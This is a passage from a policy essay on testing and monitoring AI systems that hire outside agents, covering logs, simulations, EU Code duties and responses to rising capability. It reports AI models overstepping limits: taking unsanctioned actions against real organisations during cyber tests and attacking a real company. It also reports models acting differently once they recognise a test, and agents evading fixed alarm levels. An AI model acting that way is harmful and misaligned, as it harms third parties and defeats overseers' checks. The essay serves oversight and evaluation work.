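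The UK AI Security Institute has also changed its practice, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, when this was still standard, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

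These decisions are reasonable, but they remove the test condition that would show what new remote agents add. Anthropic's suspension applies to its evaluations, while users' agents can still work with the live web. A closed test environment does not change along with the real one. The decisions also make it harder to meet the EU Code's requirement to test a model with tool access equivalent to its expected use, because the developer must show that a simulation is a good enough substitute.

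Staff can resolve part of the conflict by contacting the outside agents themselves. They send each promising agent harmless examples of the limiting step and load the saved replies into a closed copy of the directory. The system searches this copy and works with replies that real agents gave that week. Evaluators learn how good the current agents are and how well the system uses them, without giving it internet access. But the system can't ask agents questions that the staff didn't anticipate or find agents that they missed.

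A more realistic option is a gateway that forwards requests only to approved agents. It can enforce a spending limit and log each message. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related safeguard that Anthropic built for its own tests, a classifier that detects models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For a delegation test, the classifier would have to allow connections to the approved agents while still catching others.

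A gateway cannot control what a hired agent does next. The remote agent might submit a form, break into a website or hire an agent of its own, and the client would see only the result. Evaluators should therefore get operators to agree in advance to a test mode in which their agents can read but not act. For hacking or biological tasks, replies collected by staff are the better choice, because an accident would be worse than the loss of realism. A gateway is easier to justify for harmless office or research work.

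Evaluators also need to check that a closed environment has no connection to the internet. In the incidents Anthropic reported in September, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of the exercise's fictional target. A restored January environment carries a similar risk. A stranger may since have bought the web domain of an agent that shut down, so the old addresses must lead only to the recordings.

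### Do systems behave the same way in a simulation?

Moving a test into a closed environment may change the score. When Anthropic recreated the worst of its September incidents as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often than the original model had, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world, and says that designing tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

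*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

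Both studies measured safety behaviour, so they don't show that simulated tests understate what a system can do. But they suggest that a delegation test could go wrong if the system interprets it as a test of its own skill, because it may then do the third step itself instead of looking for help. The evaluators should therefore tell the system, in the same words in the January and current environments, that the aim is to complete the task and that it may hire agents. They can then compare how often it delegates in live and simulated runs. If it hires an agent in 70% of live runs on harmless tasks but only 30% of simulated runs, the simulation is probably producing too low a score.

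### Two remedies for stale benchmarks

Reid and colleagues describe the wider problem that makes repeat tests necessary. A benchmark reflects the conditions when it was built, and those conditions may be quite different six months later. In their example, an agent that books reservations passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many companies compete for the same few places, everyone expects faster replies, and the other agents have changed their strategies. The original pass is now weak evidence of how the agent will perform.

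They recommend that the organisation measure its agent against an internal baseline that it controls, so that it can tell whether the agent's behaviour has drifted even when everything outside is changing. They also recommend recalibrating the evaluation periodically by updating its simulations to match current conditions.

For a system that can hire outside agents, internal baselines and recalibration are each misleading when used alone. The internal baselines, testing with delegation off and testing in the restored January environment, would both give 16% in April if the model were unchanged, even if a new agent had raised the system's real success rate to 60%. An organisation that relied only on these baselines would see no cause for concern. Recalibration captures the new agent's effect, but it also changes the test, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from changes in the world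 and how much from the new version of the simulation.

Testing the same system in the old and new versions of the simulation at the same time lets evaluators compare results from before and after an update. Suppose the system scores 16% in the old version and 24% in the updated one in April. The update accounts for 8 points, and the evaluators can check whether its new agents explain them. If the simulation is updated again in October, and the system scores 30% in the new version and 24% in April's version on the same day, the second update accounts for 6 more points. An unexpected score in April's version would suggest a change in the system, the grader or the test software. Each recalibration requires one extra run, which is a small burden compared with losing the ability to compare results across years.

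### How deployment changes later tests

The environmental changes discussed so far had causes unrelated to the system, but a widely used system also changes its own environment. Reid and colleagues note that deploying agents helps create the conditions that any later evaluation will test. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument. AI developers usually train and test a system as if the world would stay the same after its release. In practice, people change their habits, institutions revise their rules, and operators retrain other AI systems. The paper calls the resulting difference between past performance and performance in use the "train-test-deploy gap".

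In a standard mathematical model of an agent, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a moves the world from state s to state s′ is fixed. Trivedi and colleagues make it depend on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, because others observe what the agent does and respond. Effective capability needs the same correction because the environment E(t) depends on how widely the system is used as well as on the date. It would be more accurate to write E(t, D), where D is the amount of deployment.

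Demand for a skill the system lacks could lead someone to build an agent that supplies it. If 10,000 copies of the system each spend $5 a week on help with the third step, anyone who builds a good specialist could earn up to $50,000 a week. This market didn't exist before release, so a forecast based on the growth of agents before January would be too low.

Wide use can also make help harder to get. If the specialist can handle only 1,000 jobs a day, most of the 10,000 copies must wait or pay more, and a test that runs one copy when demand is low will overstate how well most users can do. A determined user can outbid the others, so the test won't overstate what that user can do. Since danger thresholds concern the worst plausible use, evaluators should give the new demand more weight than the queues.

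Trivedi and colleagues make a theoretical argument and support it with examples from other markets, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. They accept that others may adapt very little to a weak system, and expect sharper reactions to more capable ones. They don't measure how a deployed system changes the supply of remote agents. The three-condition test can't measure this either, because it shows what the current environment adds, not how it came about.

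For some evidence of whether deployment attracts new agents, the evaluators can use the directories to count the working agents for the skills that the system most often tries to hire, and compare their growth with that for skills it seldom needs. If the first group triples after release while the second only doubles, deployment may have attracted some of the newcomers, though the same skills might have become popular for other reasons. The comparison would at least help the evaluators decide whether to keep using the old growth forecast. Until they have a few months of such data, they should schedule the first repeat test after a wide release earlier than they would based on that forecast.

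## Monitoring delegation in use and responding to a rise in capability

A repeat test covers only the agents that evaluators have found and the tasks they have thought of. Users will set other tasks, connect the system to private directories and tell it about agents that public searches miss. Delegation logs can show which steps the system delegates, to which agents, and whether jobs that used to fail now succeed. But several organisations hold parts of this information and have reasons not to share them, so nobody sees a whole chain of delegation. If the system becomes too capable for its safeguards, the organisation using it can block a particular agent fastest. The developer can restrict or withdraw a model for every customer it hosts, but not once it has published the weights.

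### What use reveals that tests miss

Suppose an agent that specializes in the third step of the invented task appears in one large customer's private directory. The developer's searches and weekly probe can't reach that directory, so the searches find nothing and the probe result stays at 16%. The customer's log would show the system sending third steps to an agent the developer doesn't know about.

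The overall success rate in use could easily hide this. If the system can hire the specialist in 5% of jobs, and the specialist succeeds 80% of the time, the third step's success rate across all jobs rises only from 20% to 23% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). A change in what users ask for could produce the same rise. The developer or customer therefore needs to break results down by remote agent.

A few results are then enough to justify a closer look. Suppose the specialist gets 8 of its first 10 jobs right. An agent no better than the system would do that well in only about one in 13,000 sets of 10 jobs. However, the system may have sent the specialist unusually easy cases, so the evaluators should test it on a fixed set of tasks before changing their estimate.

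Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare delegations. If 10 jobs a week use the specialist and staff read 1% of all transcripts, they have about a 10% chance of seeing one in a given week. Software can instead check every record for the names of remote agents and flag any that are new.

Evaluators can use logs to raise an estimate of capability but seldom to lower it, because logs show only what users have attempted. A person planning something dangerous may also use an unmonitored copy or spread the work over several accounts, so a month without suspicious delegations is weak evidence of safety.

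### What to record

Much of the information a delegation log needs also helps investigators after an accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including prompts, the model's reasoning and its actions. For each tool, it also recommends recording the version, what the agent tried to do with it, what the tool returned, any errors, and how the agent got access. It is useful to record the same details for a remote agent.

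A list of finished tasks shows only that remote agents answered, so monitoring also needs the content of requests and replies. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes identifiers, timestamps and status as insufficient without the corresponding inputs and results.

The client should also log the limits it set. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that A2A doesn't adequately express such limits, or distinguish the skills an agent claims from those someone else has confirmed. In its example, a client wants quarterly revenue figures by a deadline and within a budget of 5,000 tokens, with an explicit failure notice if the figures are unavailable.

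An invented record of one delegation might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 April, 10:32 to 10:51 |
| Job | Job 7731, step 3, with a code in place of the customer's name |
| System | Model, scaffold and settings, unchanged since January |
| Own attempt | One, which failed an automatic check |
| Search | The query, the directory, and fourth place in the results |
| Remote agent | Name, operator, version and a saved copy of its card |
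| Evidence of skill | Claimed on the card, with no independent trial |
| Limits | $10, a noon deadline, no hiring of other agents |
| Request and reply | Full text, which only authorised staff can open |
| Task states | Submitted, working, completed |
| Cost | $4 |
| Check of the reply | Passed |
| Use of the reply | The system used it unchanged |
| Outcome | The whole job succeeded |
| Trace identifier | Sent to the remote agent, which returned no records of its own |

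The record links a success to a particular agent, because the system had just failed the step alone and then used the agent's reply unchanged. But this is only one success, and the system sometimes completes the step without help. According to the entry for evidence of skill, nobody has tried this agent, so the evaluators should run their ten-task trial. The last entry records the limit of the evidence, which is that the client told the agent not to hire others but can't tell whether the agent obeyed.

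Most real jobs have no automatic check. The business or public body that deploys the system can ask users whether the result was right or count how often they repeat a request. Both are rough measures, since users may accept a wrong answer that looks convincing.

### Who sees what

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model | Requests the model writes and replies it reads, across many customers | Whether the finished job succeeded, or anything a customer does with downloaded weights |
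| Deploying organisation | Its own system's log, costs and outcomes | The remote agent's workings, or other organisations' use of it |
| Directory operator | Listings, edits to them, and searches | Whether a client hired the agent, and how well it worked |
| Remote agent's owner | The requests it receives, its own tools, and the agents it hires directly | The client's model, the wider job, and what the client did with the reply |
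| Government | Public listings, reports the law requires, and evidence from investigations | Everyday traffic between agents |

When a hosted model delegates to an outside agent, it has to write each request and read each reply, so both pass through the developer's computers even if the customer runs the scaffold. The developer could search this traffic for new remote agents across thousands of customers, if its contracts and privacy law allow.

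A deploying organisation may be able to see less of its staff's agent use than its policies depend on. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) catalogues the unapproved agents that staff run on company machines. Home-made agents were visible in fewer of the places it examined than packaged command-line agents.

The owner of a remote agent knows how the agent did its step but may not recognise the step's purpose. For example, a laboratory asked to run a routine test cannot tell whether the other steps in the task are harmless. This limits how well the owners of remote agents can screen for misuse.

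Governments can add information from public sources, such as Stein's counts of published tools. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines the use of public information to detect loss of control over AI, suggests that institutes, academics and individuals could contribute observations, such as odd agent behaviour that developers describe in forums. It concludes that serious monitoring would also need other kinds of intelligence.

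### Why nobody sees the whole chain

A remote agent may hire another agent, which buys data from a third company, but the client's log covers only the agent the client hired. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes such chains in financial services, where one job may depend on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and a further agent, each relying on somebody else's software.

Combining agents' logs takes work even within one organisation. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following a request means combining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a shared trace identifier over A2A would make it possible to follow the request directly. Some platforms keep too little to combine. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that the hosting platform Agentverse offers recent log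 entries but no searchable history, traces across agents or aggregate view of what agents do.

When the problem spans organisations, Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain. They recommend a shared way to identify agents, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a cryptographic signature from each organisation on its own part of the record. A signature stops an organisation from later denying that it reported an action, though it doesn't prove that the action happened.

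Identifying agents is difficult because no widely trusted body issues credentials for them. A commercial platform can identify the agents it hosts, but there is no comparable issuer for agents that people run on their own machines. In longer delegation chains, an agent may be able to confirm who sent it a request without knowing whether the original client authorised the work. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested this kind of workflow and concluded that later agents need a way to verify where authority began, and that this authority needs explicit limits that narrow at each handover. It cites two draft identity systems from 2026, one of which includes signed receipts for actions.

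Privacy limits how long anyone can keep the evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for approved customers. With 30-day retention, a developer that notices a change in April no longer has the transcripts from January.

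The developer could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping monthly counts of attempts and successes for each remote agent and type of step, and deleting the customers' text. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs longer for work where an accident would be severe. They would put redacted versions in incident reports and give investigators the rest on request.

Commercial secrecy is harder to work around. A company's choice of suppliers can reveal its plans, and a remote agent's owner may not want clients to learn which cheaper agents do the work. Counting delegated steps by type reveals less than listing names, but small counts can still identify a customer, especially when only one company uses a particular specialist agent.

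### Monitoring under the EU Code

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's code requires signatories to take a list of example monitoring methods into account, though they need not use every one. Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata would be the most useful for monitoring delegation, because they can cover all traffic on a hosted model. Watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use could reveal a popular new agent even when the developer has no logs. User feedback and anonymous reporting channels could help with private directories.

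A signatory that provides or deploys its own AI systems must monitor its model as part of those systems, so a developer that sells a finished assistant must monitor the model together with the assistant's tools. The code has no equally specific rule for a system that a customer builds on the same model, even though the customer's system may be the one with the private directory.

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. These evaluators could connect the model to directories that the developer hasn't tried. They can also deliberately attempt what ordinary users do not, which provides evidence that logs lack.

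### Signals from a whole population of agents

Logs from one system provide little information about what a network of agents can do together. Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork hypothesis, suggest watching for groups that solve tasks no member can solve alone, new collaborations that produce new abilities, and stable clusters in a graph of which agents work together.

The most direct evidence of a rise in capability would be tasks that a group of agents can solve but no member can solve alone. Logs can't establish that no member could solve a task alone. Someone has to give the task to each member separately, several times, with a reasonable budget, and a client can't do this for agents hidden further down the chain. A group's success may also be the work of one member, as in many of the *MS-Eval* cases.

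New collaborations are easy to count but mostly uninformative. The 2,441 entries in the Onyx index could form almost three million pairs, and most new pairs would do ordinary work. An evaluator would have to count only collaborations that complete a type of step that used to fail, the same filter that makes a single system's log manageable.

Concentration is the hardest of these signals to interpret. A common measure squares each agent's share of the work and adds the results. If ten agents have equal shares, the total is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one agent's share grows to 60% and the others divide the rest equally, the total rises to 0.38. The cause could be a powerful new specialist, a price cut or a change in a directory's ranking. If that agent's owner then registers it under ten names with 6% of the work each, the total falls to 0.05, below the original 0.10.

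*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers on three blockchains for coordinated behaviour typical of fake accounts. Fabricating or destroying a reputation had a median cost of less than six cents on all three. A population measure that relied on these reputation records would mostly measure fake accounts.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that copies, proxies and sub-agents complicate the graph. They also expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed alarm level, so they propose changing the measures and hiding them from participants. A monitoring body could still set its thresholds in advance if it shared them only with an auditor.

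Graphs of agent interactions are practical where one platform holds the data. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) mapped 448,238 interactions on the social network Moltbook and found that agents were on average 2.39 steps apart. But those interactions were mainly comments on posts, and the map does not show whether any group gained an ability.

It is also unclear how much a graph adds to the underlying transcripts. *EAIR* (2026) gave an AI auditor 100 records of agents working together, containing planted problems. The auditor could find the problems whether it had a detailed interaction graph, a bare one or none. But it had the raw records in every case, which a monitor of the open internet would lack, so the experiment doesn't show whether a graph alone would be enough.

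Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute report that the infrastructure to apply these measures "does not currently exist" for open environments, where agents meet without common rules or a central operator. The operator of a shared marketplace could collect the data. On the open internet, participants interact without a platform between them, and methods that combine partial data from volunteers are at an early stage.

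These signals are much less useful when only some organisations share their logs. If 20% of organisations share them, independently of whether their partners do, the monitor would see 36% of interactions from at least one side, but only 4% from both. It would have complete records for 0.16% of four-organisation chains (0.2⁴). Even with 80% participating, that figure would be only 41%. For now, the signals are better suited to research on closed marketplaces than to deciding whether a particular evaluation has expired.

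### Responses to a rise in capability

Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. A developer can therefore act before any harm occurs, and even before the new agent becomes widely available.

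The available responses differ in speed and in who can carry them out.

| Response | Who can do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block an agent or allow only approved ones | The deploying organisation, or the developer if it runs the scaffold | A substitute may exist, and an approved agent may hire others |
| Remove an agent from a directory | The directory operator | Clients can use another directory or contact the agent directly |
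| Cap spending or the seriousness of actions | The deploying organisation, or a payment provider for spending | Dangerous help may be cheap |
| Require human approval | The deploying organisation | Reviewers tire, and a malicious user will approve anything |
| Limit the model to vetted users, or filter its output | The developer, for models it hosts | Legitimate users lose access too |
| Withdraw the model | The developer, or an authority that orders it | It cannot reach copies of published weights |

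Blocking an agent is quick, but the evaluators must check that it works. Suppose the best specialist has raised the invented system's success rate to 60%, and the next best agent completes the third step 60% of the time. Blocking only the best specialist lowers the system's success rate to 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 45%, which is 5 points below the danger threshold. A list of approved agents is safer because it also excludes newcomers, though the organisation may lose useful help. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy on which agents a system may deal with, how much it may risk, and what behaviour ends the relationship.

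A spending limit of $20 would not stop the system from hiring the $4 specialist. Limits work better against large-scale use, but they must apply to total spending, because a system can split one large purchase into many small ones. Changes to a limit must also take effect at once. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company halves its purchasing agent's $20,000 limit during a negotiation, but the agent checks the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. Software outside the model should check the limit at the moment of payment.

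Human approval suits rare and serious decisions. If 10,000 copies of a system each hired three agents a day and each approval took one minute, reviewers would need 500 hours a day. Reviewing only the first use of each new agent would take far less time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that people get used to approving, misunderstand the risk, or accept a recommendation because the agent presented it confidently. It also warns that asking about every action can defeat the purpose of delegating. Approval by the user protects only against the system's mistakes, so someone else has to review the decision if the danger is that the user will build a weapon with the system.

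It is also hard to stop a job already under way. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) recommends that administrators be able to pause or terminate a company's agents in real time, but work those agents have delegated may continue elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any stop mechanism to keep track of every sub-task an agent has passed on. This tracking breaks down between companies, as the logs do.

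Restricting or withdrawing the model is slower and more expensive, but it reaches every customer of a hosted service. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), EU authorities can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model or system. In some circumstances, they can ask other companies to cut off the interface through which people reach an AI system. An authority could therefore act against a developer that refused to restrict or withdraw its model, but it would first have to learn about the problem.

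In the April example, the developer could sensibly first block the specialist the same day, then rerun the probe without it, and then limit the dangerous type of work to vetted users during a full evaluation. If the evaluation finds that substitutes keep the system near 50%, the developer should adopt the safeguards meant for a system above the threshold, or withdraw the model if it can't do so promptly.

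### Weights that are already public

A developer can stop offering a published model for download and change the licence for later versions, but it can't delete copies from other people's computers. The copies can run without a connection to the developer, so it can't see what they delegate or switch them off. Measure 4.2 lists recall as an option without explaining how a signatory could recall public weights. For the same reason, the duty to protect a model from theft under the code's security commitment ends once the developer makes the model's weights public.

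The people who run such a model and those who supply the missing step are then responsible for limiting it, but neither group is a dependable safeguard. A malicious user won't restrict the model to a list of approved agents, and the owner of a remote agent can't see which model a client is running. The owner could still check customers' identities and refuse certain work from everyone, as a laboratory might when asked to handle dangerous biological samples.

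A developer therefore has to allow for future agents before it publishes weights. The January result for the invented system, with its expiry date and conditions, would be adequate for a hosted model, which the developer can restrict when a condition is met. It would be a poor basis for publishing the weights, because the developer could do nothing once the result expired. For that decision, the simulated score of 60% with a strong partner matters more than the measured 16%.

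### Who should carry the duty

Developers are the strongest candidates for the main responsibility for models they host. They have the expertise to run dangerous-capability tests, can see patterns across customers, and can restrict a model for everyone. They also chose to release it. The objection is that they can't anticipate every use. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when a customer combines a model with particular tools and permissions, so nobody can finish the risk assessment before the model reaches the customer.

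Deployers know those details and control budgets, approvals and private directories. But a small business cannot evaluate whether its assistant has become useful for making weapons, and thousands of businesses would duplicate one another's tests. Malicious deployers would ignore the duty to test. It is more reasonable to ask deployers to keep delegation logs, enforce limits and tell the developer when a new agent completes a kind of work that used to fail.

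EU law doesn't yet make this exchange of information dependable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that no participant has a complete view. Under the AI Act, companies that build on a model are expected to manage risks with information from its developer, but that information may be late or too general. The EU has also delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

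Directory operators are well placed to notice new agents. One operator could confirm who owns an agent, keep every version of its card, publish a feed of changes, and remove agents that do serious harm. This would save each developer from repeating the same searches. But the operator doesn't know which step is the bottleneck for each client, seldom sees the work agents do, and may earn more by listing more agents. A strict directory could also lose listings to a laxer one.

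The law is of little help here either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies supplying tools to agents often fall outside the AI Act's roles of model provider and system provider, so their responsibilities are set mostly by contract. A directory operator or the owner of a remote agent could be in the same position. Narrow duties to verify owners and preserve the history of listings would be easier to justify than a general duty to judge how dangerous every agent is, which would require operators to know what every possible client lacks.

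Somebody must also combine what these parties report. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect under the Act. The office had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on AI safety or enforcement, so it could not inspect large numbers of raw logs. It could more easily compare monthly counts and ask developers to test the few remote agents that appear in several companies' reports.
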